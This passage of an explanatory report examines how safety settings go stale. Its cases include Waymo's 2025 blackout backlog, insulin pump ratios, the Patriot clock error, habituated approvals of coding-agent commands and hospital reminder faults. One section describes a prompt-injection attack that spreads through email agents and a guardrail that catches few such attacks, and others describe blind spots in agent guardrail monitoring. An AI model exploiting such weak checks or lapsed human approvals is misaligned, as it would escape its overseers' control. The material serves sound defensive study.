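The researchers then gave the shield the correct mass and forces without changing the controller, and the collisions stopped at every setting they tried. When the brakes were weak, the repair reduced performance somewhat because the shield now kept a longer distance and intervened more often. When the brakes were stronger than before, the vehicle reached its goal more often with the repaired shield, so the outdated one had been restricting it without making it safer.

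Retraining the controller as well made little difference in most cases. It helped mainly when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before. The repair caused only a small loss, which Stolz and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of the task. They expect larger losses in more complex systems.

The experiment is good evidence that a shield with sound logic can fail just because its numbers are wrong. It is weaker evidence that the repair is easy, because the simulator supplied the exact new mass and braking force. The operator of a real van would have to measure them, or at least know that somebody had loaded more cargo. The shield's intervention rate was also an unreliable sign of a problem. When the vehicle was lighter, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle did its task as well as before or better.

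A shield can tolerate some error if its designers build in a margin. But the margin can't cover a large change because, as Stolz and colleagues point out, it has to be tight or the machine becomes too cautious.

### The San Francisco power cut

Growth can make a rule unworkable even if its physical assumptions still hold. Rules about when a machine should ask a human are especially vulnerable, because each added machine brings more questions for people to answer. The best-documented case occurred during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when robotaxis run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo stopped in the streets and blocked traffic.

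A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services.

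The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
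| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later put the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

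The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency.

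In the days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation had created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo was now refining it to match the company's current scale.

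This rule closely fits the definition of a stale setting. It was meant to keep a car from entering an intersection at the wrong moment, and it depended on somebody answering quickly. When answers no longer came quickly, it left cars standing at intersections, sometimes in the way of emergency crews.

The figures don't show how much of the disruption came from the rule. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include those caused by ordinary congestion, other people's erratic driving and waits behind other stationary vehicles. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably wasn't the cause there. The power cut would also have jammed the city to some extent without any robotaxis. Waymo's account of the spike is stronger evidence about the mechanism than any of the counts.

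### How a backlog grows with the fleet

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a rule can fail. Suppose each car in a blackout meets a dark signal every 3 minutes and asks for confirmation 10% of the time. Fifty cars would then make fewer than 2 requests a minute, and 1,000 cars would make about 33.

Suppose also that ten assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars are moving and each requests help once every 30 minutes on average, about 33 requests arrive each minute. That is 13 more than the assistants can answer, so a queue forms. The queue stops growing at about 400 cars, because waiting cars make no new requests and the 600 still moving make only 20 a minute.

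| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at the start | Cars standing still once the queue settles | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 500 | 17 | 8 | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 | 33 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 2,000 | 67 | 1,400 | 70 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 500 to 1,000 cars multiplies the number of stopped cars by about 50. Beyond roughly 600 cars, every car added to the fleet means one more car standing in the street. An operator who watched the rule work at 500 cars would have had little warning. (Real requests arrive in bunches, so some queueing would start earlier than these averages suggest.)

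The queue also builds up gradually. In the example, about 250 cars are stopped after half an hour and the number is still rising, which is one reason to act early. Suspending the ride service stops new trips, but the cars already out have to get past dark signals to reach a depot or a parking space. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

The operator could clear the queue by changing any one of three numbers. With 20 assistants, it could answer 40 requests a minute, enough for all 1,000 cars. It could also halve the share of signals at which a car asks, from 10% to 5%, or take half the cars off the road. On a normal day none of these changes would seem necessary, because few signals are dark and the cars' questions don't all come at once.

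Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Waymo's real fleet because the company has not published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports only that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, replied to an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey, and none disclosed how often its remote assistants step in.

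### Fixing the rule, the staffing or the fleet

Waymo mainly changed how many requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests at dark signals. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests, so that staff can respond sooner. Both changes directly address the fault of 20 December, but they depend on a person or system recognising a blackout. A flood or an earthquake could cause a surge of requests about something other than traffic lights.

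Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the outage an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

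Koopman's diagnosis and Waymo's are compatible. A rule for asking a human works only if there are enough staff to answer the questions, and when there aren't, people can blame either an outdated rule or inadequate staffing. Koopman's point about timing is harder to answer, because Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after requests surged and nearly six hours after the first signals went dark.

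Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including a requirement for backup staff during catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both argued that a robotaxi company should have to meet extra permit conditions once its fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman called the outage "just a shot across the bow" and warned that an earthquake would have been worse.

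San Francisco made a similar request to the CPUC, asking that companies have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and update them when a fleet or its service area grows. This would make growth a reason to recheck a setting. The city had some reason to be impatient. SFMTA describes an emergency in June 2025, six months before the power cut, in which dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

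In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that are relevant to the events of 20 December. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The DMV had published a first draft of the rules in August 2024, so the outage did not prompt them.

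The rules also require companies to report when their vehicles get stuck, but that requirement would not have covered most of what happened in San Francisco. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that an "immobilization" counts only if somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives on doesn't count. Under that definition, Waymo would have had to report at most the roughly 4% of its 1,593 stops that ended in a retrieval.

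The CPUC's two-minute measure does capture such waits, but Waymo treats the data in its regular reports as confidential. At a CPUC conference in January 2026, the company's representative at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the total three weeks later. In March, it still declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

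In August 2026 the CPUC approved an expansion of Waymo's robotaxi service across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Every expansion changes the ratio of cars to assistants unless the company hires assistants in proportion.

In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued a software update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. On 18 November, cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem and blocked intersections because they would not or could not cross the water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It is unclear whether Waymo's changes after San Antonio contributed to this.

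Waymo paused the San Francisco service that day only after cars had begun to get stuck. Five days later, it stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m., ahead of more storms, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*. A pause like this works whether the cars drive too cautiously or not cautiously enough in water, but it leaves the city without robotaxis while it lasts.

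## How changes in users and purpose undo a setting

A setting that fits a person can go out of date when that person changes, even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same. This can happen with insulin pumps. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and a pump supplies it under the skin around the clock. Too little insulin lets blood sugar rise, and too much can make a person collapse.

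### Insulin pumps and growing children

Three numbers largely determine how much insulin a pump gives. The basal rate is the steady background supply of insulin, in units per hour. The carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers, and the pump uses it to suggest a dose for a meal. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose, and the pump uses it to suggest extra insulin when a reading is too high. People differ so much that the pump described in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* accepts carbohydrate ratios from 1 to 150 grams.

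Clinicians often calculate the first values from the total daily dose, which is the amount of insulin a person needs in a day. *Long-term efficacy and safety of sensor-augmented pump for type 1 diabetes* gives the formulas that one hospital department uses:

carbohydrate ratio = 450 / daily dose

correction factor = 1,700 / daily dose

basal rate = 30% to 40% of the daily dose / 24 hours

The staff then fine-tune the values using glucose readings. The table applies the formulas to an invented example of a child whose daily need doubles over two years, with the basal share at 35%.

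| Daily dose needed | Basal rate | Carbohydrate ratio | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 0.29 units per hour | 22.5 g per unit | 85 mg/dL per unit |
| 30 units | 0.44 units per hour | 15 g per unit | 57 mg/dL per unit |
| 40 units | 0.58 units per hour | 11.3 g per unit | 43 mg/dL per unit |

Suppose nobody adjusts the pump's settings after the first day. Two years later, the pump gives 2.7 units of insulin for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, when the child needs 5.3. The missing insulin leaves the child's glucose about 113 mg/dL too high, which is more than the width of the usual target range (70 to 180 mg/dL). The correction dose is also half what it should be, so it removes only half the excess.

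A growing child needs more insulin because their body is getting larger and because puberty hormones make it respond less to each unit. These changes take months or years. Illness can raise the need within a day, because stress hormones raise blood glucose. Exercise can lower it within an hour, because working muscles take up glucose with less help from insulin. The same carbohydrate ratio may therefore give too little insulin when a child has flu and too much when that child plays football. The delivery van's engineers could add a safety margin by keeping extra distance, but an insulin dose can't be made safer by always erring in one direction, because too much and too little are both dangerous.

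Real settings can change nearly as much as those in the example. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, young people who had just switched from injections to a partly automated pump started with an average carbohydrate ratio of 16.2 g per unit. The average fell to 12.8 g after three months and 10.1 g by the end of the year, so they got 60% more insulin for the same meal. Growth explains only part of this, since the switch to automated dosing was also a reason to choose stronger values.

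*Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* covers 48 months of pump use. The insulin given per 10 g of carbohydrate rose 1.5-fold, so the settings did change. But the share of time that users' glucose stayed in the target range fell, and the researchers suspect that the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios had not been adjusted enough. The fall may have other causes. Users took one or two fewer mealtime doses a day than the 5.5 they began with, and some may have misjudged how much carbohydrate they ate.

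Clinics typically review insulin settings a few times a year. A Saudi children's clinic reviewed them every one to three months once a patient was stable, according to *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes*. For insulin doses in general, not only those delivered by pump, *Impact of a Novel Insulin Management Service on Non-insulin Pharmaceutical Expenses* gives 90 to 180 days as the usual interval. If the invented child's insulin need grows at a steady rate, doses set at one visit are about 8% too small after three months and 16% too small after six.

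These figures count scheduled appointments and leave out the changes families make between them. *Excess weight gain during insulin pump therapy* describes a hospital in Wisconsin that saw its patients every quarter and also taught families to adjust insulin for illness and exercise. Clinic appointments can't keep up with a bout of flu, so families have to make some adjustments at home.

Retuning an insulin pump takes more than rerunning the formula that gave its starting settings. *Analysis of insulin pump settings in children and adolescents* found that 292 young users took larger mealtime doses and smaller correction doses than a standard formula gives. The daily pattern of basal rates also differed by age. Pumps that adjust insulin automatically still rely on some of these values. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* found that users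 of one such system who had stronger settings spent more time in the target range and had slightly more low readings.

### Approvals that become routine

Users' habits can also change what a setting does. When an agent has to ask before it runs each command, the rule protects the user only if they refuse the dangerous ones. The user is therefore part of the check and, like a guardrail, has a true-positive rate, which is the share of dangerous commands they refuse.

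Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, had a research vendor measure that rate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The approval rule stayed the same throughout, but it lost about two-thirds of its effect.

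Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check in its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so the 13.6% may be lower than it would be at work. These objections are weaker explanations for the decline within a session, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

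In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve them too, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, so the gap between the two figures is at best indirect evidence that people approve commands out of habit.

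Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

The same users interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

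That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also requires manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they already wanted. Heavy users may also have been more willing to let an agent run from the start, in which case the curve partly reflects differences between users rather than changes in their behavior.

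Interrupting also can't fully replace approval, because an interruption may come after an email has gone out, whereas a refusal would have stopped it from being sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would still take four irreversible ones.

Outside Anthropic, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. The approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the most experience than in the tenth where they had the least. Reviewers' detailed comments on the code fell by 22%.

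The rise in approvals does not seem to be a reasonable response to better code from the agents. Approvals rose as each reviewer gained experience, rather than with the date, and the typical submission did not get smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to come back, which the study attributes to growing queues. Slower reviews could in principle be more careful ones, but the drop in comments favours the study's explanation.

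A rule that requires approval may therefore remain in place when it has little effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration states. Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It* warns designers of adaptive permission systems that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or need to keep working. A system that learned from those approvals would turn them into lasting permissions.

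Users can do the same thing themselves by choosing "always allow". According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this choice spares people from fatigue but silently widens what they trust the agent with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files. People rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often sessions cause damage. They do show that bad prompts contribute to the problem as well as tired users.

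### The Patriot at Dhahran

A change of purpose can be more abrupt than a change of habit, as happened with the Patriot air-defence system. Its designers built it to protect Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at one site. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it from fixed positions against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

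On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office report requested by Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked only inside a small window, called the range gate, around that point. It based this prediction on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds.

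The number 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimal. The computer's 24-bit storage cut it off slightly early. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the stored value was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The error after 100 hours was therefore:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds

GAO's figures show how this error moved the window:

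| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The shift equals the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either distance is far more than the system could tolerate, because it lost its target once the window had moved by half its width, after about 20 hours.

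The Army had a warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work out how long a Patriot could run. They assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February.

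On 21 February, the project office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a correction was on its way, but it did not define "very long". The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange. Until then, users could have reset the clock by restarting the system every few hours, which took only 60 to 90 seconds each time.

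The failure came from a software error that had been harmless in the Patriot's original use. According to GAO, the error grew with running time, and long runs were new. Skeel, a computer scientist, thought this explanation incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer converts both times with the same flawed number, nearly all of the error cancels. Over one second, the tracking window for a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second would be off by only about 2 millimetres.

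Skeel found that the error stopped cancelling because of a change made to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer could then subtract a flawed time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.3433 seconds. On this account, two changes of purpose combined to cause the failure. The Patriot was used against faster targets, which led to the incomplete repair, and in fixed positions, which led to the long runs that made the mismatch large.

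The Patriot is only partly an example of a stale setting, because it also had a software fault that an engineer could find and fix. The stale part was the unwritten assumption that nobody would run the system for days. Restarting it at least every eight hours would have kept the target inside the window even with the faulty software. That might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

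### New tasks under an old threshold

A much smaller change of task can make a threshold wrong for a language-model agent. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for email agents. It is meant to catch malicious instructions that spread by getting an agent to copy them into its replies. DonkeyRail compares each reply with the emails the agent has retrieved and flags the reply if too much of the wording matches.

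Xiao set the guardrail's threshold on 192 harmless replies, separately for each of two language models, Luna and Sol. At these thresholds, the guardrail flagged none of those replies. Xiao then tested each threshold on 192 new harmless replies. The kinds of task were the same (acknowledging a message, quoting a record, paraphrasing one and reusing a template), but the requests had new wording and the records a new format. The guardrail now flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (36%).

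Xiao changed the requests and the records at the same time, so either could be responsible. In an earlier run, in which the request templates stayed the same, the threshold raised no false alerts on the test replies either, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The percentages don't apply to a real inbox, because half of the test tasks asked for quotation or template reuse.

At the guardrail's default threshold, which is less strict about false alarms, quotation and template-reuse tasks caused 68 of the 70 false alerts on Luna's replies and 96 of the 98 on Sol's. The guardrail flagged every reply that reproduced the requested text in full. Sol did this in 93 of 96 such tasks and Luna in only 30, so the model that followed instructions better was flagged more often. An operator who upgraded to a more obedient model could see false alarms rise for that reason alone.

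Part of this guardrail's problem existed from the start, so resetting the threshold would not have fixed it. Its AUROC for distinguishing Luna's successful attacks from its harmless replies was only 0.64, and the stricter threshold caught one of 19 attacks.

Xiao also shows why a change of purpose can make any threshold based on text alone fail. A copied contact list may be a leak in one job and exactly what the user asked for in another. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, record and reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A check based only on the text must give the same answer for both cases in a pair, so it is right in exactly half of the cases. A check with access to the policy got all 128 right. Although the result is true by construction, it implies that if an operator gives an agent a job with different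 rules about what it may share, the guardrail needs access to those rules, and changing the threshold won't provide it.

### Permission lists and new tools

An agent's permission list can also go out of date when the operator connects it to a new tool. Suppose an assistant may read a calendar and send email, and the operator then gives it access to the customer database. The email permission has not changed, but it now lets the assistant send customer records to strangers. Checking the new tool by itself would miss this, because the danger comes from the combination. Going from 6 tools to 12 raises the number of pairs to check from 15 to 66.

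In *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Uber describe how they keep an agent's guardrail up to date. Production agents often get new prompts, tools, data sources and connections to other software, so the list of what an agent may do has to change too. The team has a language model draft the first list from the agent's code and product requirements. The guardrail then monitors real traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds legitimate requests that the list missed.

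How an outdated list fails depends on its type. When an agent gains a feature, a list of permitted requests fails closed, blocking legitimate requests that nobody had thought to include. Pal and colleagues found that such lists often block too much even without a change like this. A list of forbidden requests fails open, because it doesn't cover the misuse of tools that did not exist when it was written. The Uber guardrail combines both types and detected 93.5% of requests outside an agent's intended job, compared with 57.3% for a generic guardrail. Some of that gain comes from tailoring the list to one agent, and a closely tailored list needs more revision when the agent changes.

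Broad entries need less upkeep because they rarely block anything, and they are common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

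A rule like that applies to whatever the computer can access at the time. If a user allows Python programs in March and stores the password to a company database on the same machine in June, the rule covers the database from then on. A permitted program can also change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approving the command allows whatever code the script contains.

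## How a stale setting can be noticed

Operators usually hear about a setting that fails closed. A customer complains when a guardrail blocks a harmless message, and a robotaxi that waits too long at a dark traffic light holds up the traffic behind it. A setting that fails open is much harder to notice. The guardrail passes a harmful message in the same way as a harmless one, and people don't notice that an alarm is missing if they didn't know to expect it.

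### Missing reminders at a Boston hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in the patient-record software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The software showed doctors a reminder when a patient's record met certain conditions. One reminder suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid gland.

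In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still looked for code 40. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the software for a comparison of vendors' systems when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the reminder the next day, more than three years after the code changed.

The decline had been hard to see because patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered the reminder, and new patients would not have triggered it in their first year anyway. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

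The team then graphed all 201 active reminders and found a second silent fault. Somebody had added two conditions, apparently by accident, that stopped a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds from appearing. By the time the team saw the gap on the graph, the reminder was working again. The other two faults produced too many reminders.

| Reminder | Estimated error | Duration | How it came to light |
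|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | 9,774 missing | Over 3 years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test | 176,708 missing | 850 days | On a graph, after the fault had ended |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users reported it immediately |
| Heart drugs | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

After the upgrade, the software suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, which is difficult to overlook. (The counts overstate the number of patients, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.)

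Strictly, only the thyroid reminder was a stale setting, since nobody had changed its rule. The lead reminder went wrong because somebody edited it, but it failed just as silently. Four faults at one hospital are a small sample, and the hospital had written its own software. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) later described nine more faults from a range of healthcare organisations in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*. These also included both missing and unwanted alerts.

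The 2016 study also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's information systems. Twenty-seven said their organisation had experienced at least one such malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, but only six from reviewing data on how the alerts performed. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the proportions may not hold for other hospitals. Silent faults are probably also more common than the survey suggests, because hospitals that rely on users' reports are less likely to learn of them.

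### How many cases it takes

Missed alarms are also hard to find because harmful cases are rare. A hypothetical calculation for the customer-service guardrail illustrates the difference.

Suppose a message filter's false-positive rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. Staff run the filter on a fresh sample of 1,000 messages that they know to be harmless, and treat 16 or more flags as a sign of trouble. This test detects the doubling about 84% of the time, and gives a false alarm about 5% of the time if the rate is still 1%. A busy service receives 1,000 harmless messages within minutes.

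Suppose the true-positive rate has fallen from 75% to 57%. With 40 harmful messages, staff could treat 25 or fewer catches as a warning. This rule would give a false warning about 5% of the time and detect the fall about 80% of the time. But if staff can confirm only four harmful messages a month, they need ten months to collect 40.

Those 40 messages also have to include harmful messages that the guardrail missed. If staff mostly learn of harmful messages because the guardrail flagged them, the catch rate will look high even when it has fallen. To find the misses, they would have to read messages that the guardrail allowed. On a day with 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages, about one allowed message in 4,000 is harmful, so staff would have to read roughly 60,000 allowed messages to detect the same fall with similar reliability.

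Counting flags on harmless messages can give a faster warning. In the earlier bell-curve example, an update that lowered every score by 0.5 cut the true-positive rate from 75% to 57% and the average number of flags per 1,000 harmless messages from 10 to 2.4. An operator who treated four or fewer flags per 1,000 harmless messages as suspicious would detect this update about 90% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false warning. The method fails if only the harmful messages score lower, for instance because attackers have found new wording.

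### Replaying stored cases

The estimated-rate check and the AUROC rule both replay stored cases after a software update. Operators of rule-based systems can do something similar, called regression testing. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than a rule's author test every existing rule in the live system after a major upgrade or any rule change.

A replay catches changes in the component, but it can miss changes in the data the component receives because the stored cases are old. With the thyroid reminder, a test patient saved before November 2009 would have carried the old drug code, so the reminder would have appeared and the test would have passed. The operator has to add recent cases to the store, entered the way staff enter them now.

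### Control charts

A control chart plots a number over time, such as flags per day, with limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits probably has a specific cause that somebody should look for. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends such charts for monitoring medical AI. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real change.

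Charts need only counts that most systems already log. The table continues the bell-curve example, with 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages a day:

| What happens | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 75 | 1,075 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 3,400 | 88 | 3,488 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 240 | 57 | 297 |
| Only harmful messages' scores fall by 0.5 | 1,000 | 57 | 1,057 |

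With limits three standard deviations from the average, the normal range runs from about 980 to 1,170 flags. The chart would reveal the second and third cases on the first day. In the last case, the guardrail misses 43 attacks a day instead of 25, but the chart looks normal because a drop of 18 flags is well within ordinary variation. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes the same objection to monitoring a guardrail's block rate, since harm that the guardrail misses counts as allowed traffic.

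Real counts vary more than this because of weekends, holidays and growth. Wright and colleagues had to adjust for the day of the week and the long-term trend before estimating how many reminders were missing. Slow changes are also easy to miss. If a hospital had recalculated the limits for its thyroid reminder every few months from recent counts, the limits would have fallen along with the number of reminders.

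*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports an earlier comparison of six statistical methods for spotting unusual counts. All six detected known malfunctions in four hospital alert systems, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody knows about.

False alarms are the main drawback of control charts. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* reports on seven hospital laboratories that used the charts for about 11 months to watch for errors in their blood measurements. The charts gave 173 alerts, and staff confirmed 52 of them (30%) as real problems. On average, each laboratory got about two alerts a month, of which fewer than one was a real problem. A laboratory can probably check that many alerts, but a company with 200 charts might not be able to.

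### Tests for changed inputs

An operator can also test, without labels, whether incoming cases or their scores still resemble the old ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a guardrail's most recent 100 scores with a fixed reference sample. In 87% of the runs, the test raised an alarm after the traffic changed and raised none on a matching stream that did not change. The average delay was about 40 messages.

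The task was fairly easy, because the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful. Leong also stresses that the experiment measured detection of changed scores, not of lost accuracy. Only some shifts in the data make a model worse, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* gives the example of a tool that predicted blood culture results in an emergency department. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its control limits, but the tool's accuracy stayed within its limits, so an operator who retuned the tool because of the changed patient mix would have gained little.

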